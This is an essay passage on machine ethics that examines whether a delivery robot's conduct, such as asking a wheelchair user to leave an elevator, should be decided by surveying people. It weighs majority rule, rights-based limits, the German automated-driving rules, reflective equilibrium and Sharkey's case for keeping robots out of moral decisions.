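Majority rule is reasonable when losses are minor and spread around. Its best defence is that majorities usually shift, so a person who loses the vote about elevators may win the one about greetings. A designer who decides alone is also an even smaller minority. Here, though, the same people lose on the question that matters most to them. A threshold for unacceptable actions might not protect them either. Even if all 30 people who prefer yielding marked the request to leave as unacceptable, they would fall short of one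 third.

The designer could count groups separately and require a majority of wheelchair users to agree as well. Baum mentions the US Senate, which protects small states by giving every state two seats. But someone has to define the groups, and Baum also mentions gerrymandering, in which a party draws district boundaries to its own advantage.

### Choices the designer has already made

Baum's main objection is that society has no single combined view for a robot to follow. The designer has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and different decisions can produce very different behaviour. The designer can't leave these decisions to the survey, because someone has to decide who can vote before any vote is held. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

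Each decision could change the result at the elevator:

- Whose views count: A self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive ignores everyone else affected by its pollution. A delivery company that surveys only its customers would similarly ignore the people waiting for the elevator.
- How to measure them: Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast, so that a questionnaire and a record of their driving would give opposite answers. Likewise, someone may tell a survey that the robot should ask people to leave, then object when they see it happen.
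- How to combine them: Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned obscenities from a vocal minority who kept talking to it. A robot that learned from feedback at the elevator would listen mostly to the staff who use it every day, and not at all to a wheelchair user who had stopped coming.

Seth Baum (2020) concludes that a designer can't avoid ethical decisions by running a survey. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) agree in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, arguing that combining people's opinions moves the moral choices into the procedure, where they are harder to see.

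This objection seems correct, but it doesn't show that the designer should decide alone. Choosing whom to ask doesn't determine what they will say, and Seth Baum accepts that a survey can make designers impose their own views less. A designer who writes the rule without a survey also has to decide whose interests count. Baum thinks such decisions can matter more than whether the designer uses a survey. The designer should therefore publish these decisions along with the survey results, so that other people can challenge them.

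Changing who takes part in a survey can be legitimate. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* summarises a later paper in which Baum argues that ethics is needed to tell good manipulations from bad ones. Recruiting extra wheelchair users or extra couriers deliberately changes the result. The designer has to explain, with reasons from outside the survey, why adding wheelchair users is fair and adding couriers isn't.

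### Setting limits before the vote

Baum and Slavkovik divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. The machine first identifies what matters morally about each option, then works out which options are permissible, and finally chooses one of those. If the designer has already ruled out making a wheelchair user leave and uses the survey only in the last stage, the preference of the 70 has no effect.

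One possible limit comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who proposed that some decisions should belong to particular individuals whatever everyone else prefers. Whether to get out of the elevator seems like one of those decisions. The robot could explain its errand and ask, but the person inside would decide. Sen also showed that this condition can conflict with other attractive conditions, so it can't always hold.

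The law can set limits too. An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published rules for self-driving cars in June 2017. According to iMOVE Australia, one rule prohibits "any distinction between individuals based on personal features" when an accident is unavoidable, and lists age, gender, and physical or mental constitution as examples.

This rule conflicts with public opinion. Dizikes (2018), in *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?*, reports that the Moral Machine's nearly 40 million decisions showed especially strong preferences for sparing humans over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old. A car that favoured the young over the old would break the German rule, however many people shared that preference. The 2017 voting system also describes victims by age and sex, so its designers would have to remove those features wherever the rule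 was binding. This would fit their view that the law comes first. Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine study, told Dizikes that he hoped to involve the public in such decisions, which is a more modest aim than letting the survey results decide them.

The German rule prohibits distinctions based on physical constitution, so applying it literally to an elevator would stop the robot from giving a wheelchair user priority. In an unavoidable crash, everyone involved may die, and the rule stops the car from ranking their lives. But at the elevator, the wheelchair affects how much the person loses by getting out. A better rule there would be that the robot may not leave anyone without access because of a disability.

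People can reasonably ask who gave the commission the right to set these limits, since nobody elected its members. Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* describes them as legal scholars, scientists, and industry and church representatives, among others, led by a former constitutional judge. However, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published a report that includes a chapter on its discussions and unresolved issues, and the government adopted a plan that August to implement its rules. This gives critics more to argue with than 40 million survey responses do. A rule against ranking people by age also protects groups that would fare worse if popular preference decided.

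Experts can still disagree about where to set the limit. Baum and Slavkovik describe a program deciding whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked child. If an option needs at least two considerations in its favour, the program is only allowed to leave the picture up. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is allowed. In the elevator case, a limit this strict might rule out both asking and yielding when the package is medicine, so the designer would still need a way to choose the less bad action.

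### Using the answers as evidence

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) argue in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that preferences like those in the Moral Machine can't directly set policy but shouldn't be disregarded. Their approach adapts a method of the philosopher John Rawls. As *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* explains, policymakers gather people's intuitions about a range of cases, apply several ethical theories to the same cases, and look for conflicts. They then revise the theories or the intuitions until the two fit together better.

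For the elevator, the designer could first check the majority's answers for bias. One test, also associated with Rawls, is to have respondents rank the actions again as if they didn't know whether they would be the sender, the recipient or the wheelchair user. If support for asking the person to leave fell from 70% to 30%, many of the original answers probably depended on not being the one who has to get out. The designer could then consider several principles. Equal access counts against the request, and so does minimising harm if the package can wait five minutes. When the principles agree and the majority's view loses majority support in the test, the designer has good grounds to overrule it.

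Popular preference can also correct a designer's principles. A designer might start with the principle that a robot always yields to people. If nearly everyone, including wheelchair users, wants a robot carrying blood for an operation to go first, the principle is probably too simple.

This seems more sensible than either following the count or ignoring it, but it gives the designer a lot of freedom. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* admits that it isn't clear how to decide whether to revise the theory or the intuition. A designer could therefore accept the results they like and call the others biased. This would be harder if they wrote down the tests for bias before the survey and applied them to welcome results too, though they would still need to use judgment.

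Discussion may not settle the matter either. Feffer and colleagues hope that debate can help where voting treats minorities badly. Baum warns that groups can fall into groupthink and favour their own members, and that careful thought can lead to strange conclusions. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, concluded that people shouldn't have children, which would end humanity. If the designer holds a discussion before the vote, it should include wheelchair users, and the designer shouldn't assume that it improves people's answers.

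### Keeping robots out of moral decisions

Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, argues that robots lack the moral competence for situations that are ambiguous, have no single correct answer and require an understanding of the people involved, so the responsible choice is to keep robots out of them. Examples include looking after children or older people, and even a robot bartender might have to decide who shouldn't get another drink. The designers of the elevator robot could follow this advice by giving it a freight elevator, restricting it to quiet hours or having a member of staff decide.

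Other researchers would rather keep improving robots' ethical abilities. They argue that trying to teach ethics to machines will help people understand ethics, and that tests will reveal what the machines can't do. Sharkey accepts the first point but doubts the second, because developers prefer showing their robot's strengths to looking for its limitations. Sharkey also thinks people can tell that leaving children with a robot nanny is a bad idea without trying it.

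An advocate of surveys could reply that the robot doesn't need moral competence, because people have already made the moral judgment and the robot only looks up the result. This works when the situation is easy to recognise, but the robot still has to detect that the person in the elevator is crying or hasn't heard the question. Sharkey similarly contrasts a robot that must interpret a social situation as it happens with a medical adviser program that receives its information offline.

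Sharkey's assessment of what robots can do is from 2017. Some language models now predict average opinions about everyday behaviour very well from written descriptions, though they have done worse with videos. The list of situations to avoid should therefore be based on current tests. Sharkey's point about responsibility doesn't depend on the technology. The people who build and deploy a robot are responsible for what it does, and calling the robot "ethical" can hide this. Saying that the public chose the robot's behaviour could hide it just as well.

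Sharkey's criterion, taken strictly, would exclude robots from most places with people in them, since almost any meeting in a corridor is a little ambiguous. Sharkey doesn't want that, and says robots can be useful in many situations. Ambiguity alone seems a weak reason to keep a robot away when the worst outcome is a moment of awkwardness.

### Where manners end

Baum and Slavkovik point out that discussions of machine morality often include decency, cultural conventions and safety as well as right and wrong. The case for letting popular preference decide is much stronger for some of these than for others.

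Acceptance may be most of what matters for etiquette. If most people in a building prefer a robot to chime instead of saying hello, they probably aren't mistaken about greetings. The designer should ask the people who will hear the chime, and add a light for those who can't hear it, but can otherwise follow the majority. When an action could damage someone's health, invade their privacy or block their access to a building, acceptance by other people isn't enough to justify it. The survey can still help to choose among the actions that respect those interests.

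People disagree about which choices popular preference should decide. In the same elevator, letting a hurried visitor go first is good manners, but making a wheelchair user leave affects access. Losing a board game to a child on purpose may be kind or dishonest. A robot that refuses to bring an alcoholic a drink may be protecting the person's health or overriding their right to decide. A two-minute wait is a small nuisance if it happens once, but it begins to look like unequal access if the robot's policy makes the same few people wait every morning.

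Baum describes "protected" values, which people won't give up for any amount of something else. If one person thinks nobody may ever make a disabled passenger get out and another thinks nothing may ever delay medicine, no weighted average represents both faithfully. A survey can ask whether any benefit would make an action acceptable. A firm "no" from the people the action affects suggests that they see it as a matter of rights, though either they or a majority that sees it as a matter of manners could be wrong.

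Asking the majority where the boundary lies would bring back the original problem, because the 70 may sincerely believe that giving up an elevator is a small courtesy. If the affected group raises a serious objection, it is safer to take the situation out of the vote until someone has examined it. In the meantime, the robot can yield if the package can wait, and call staff if it can't.
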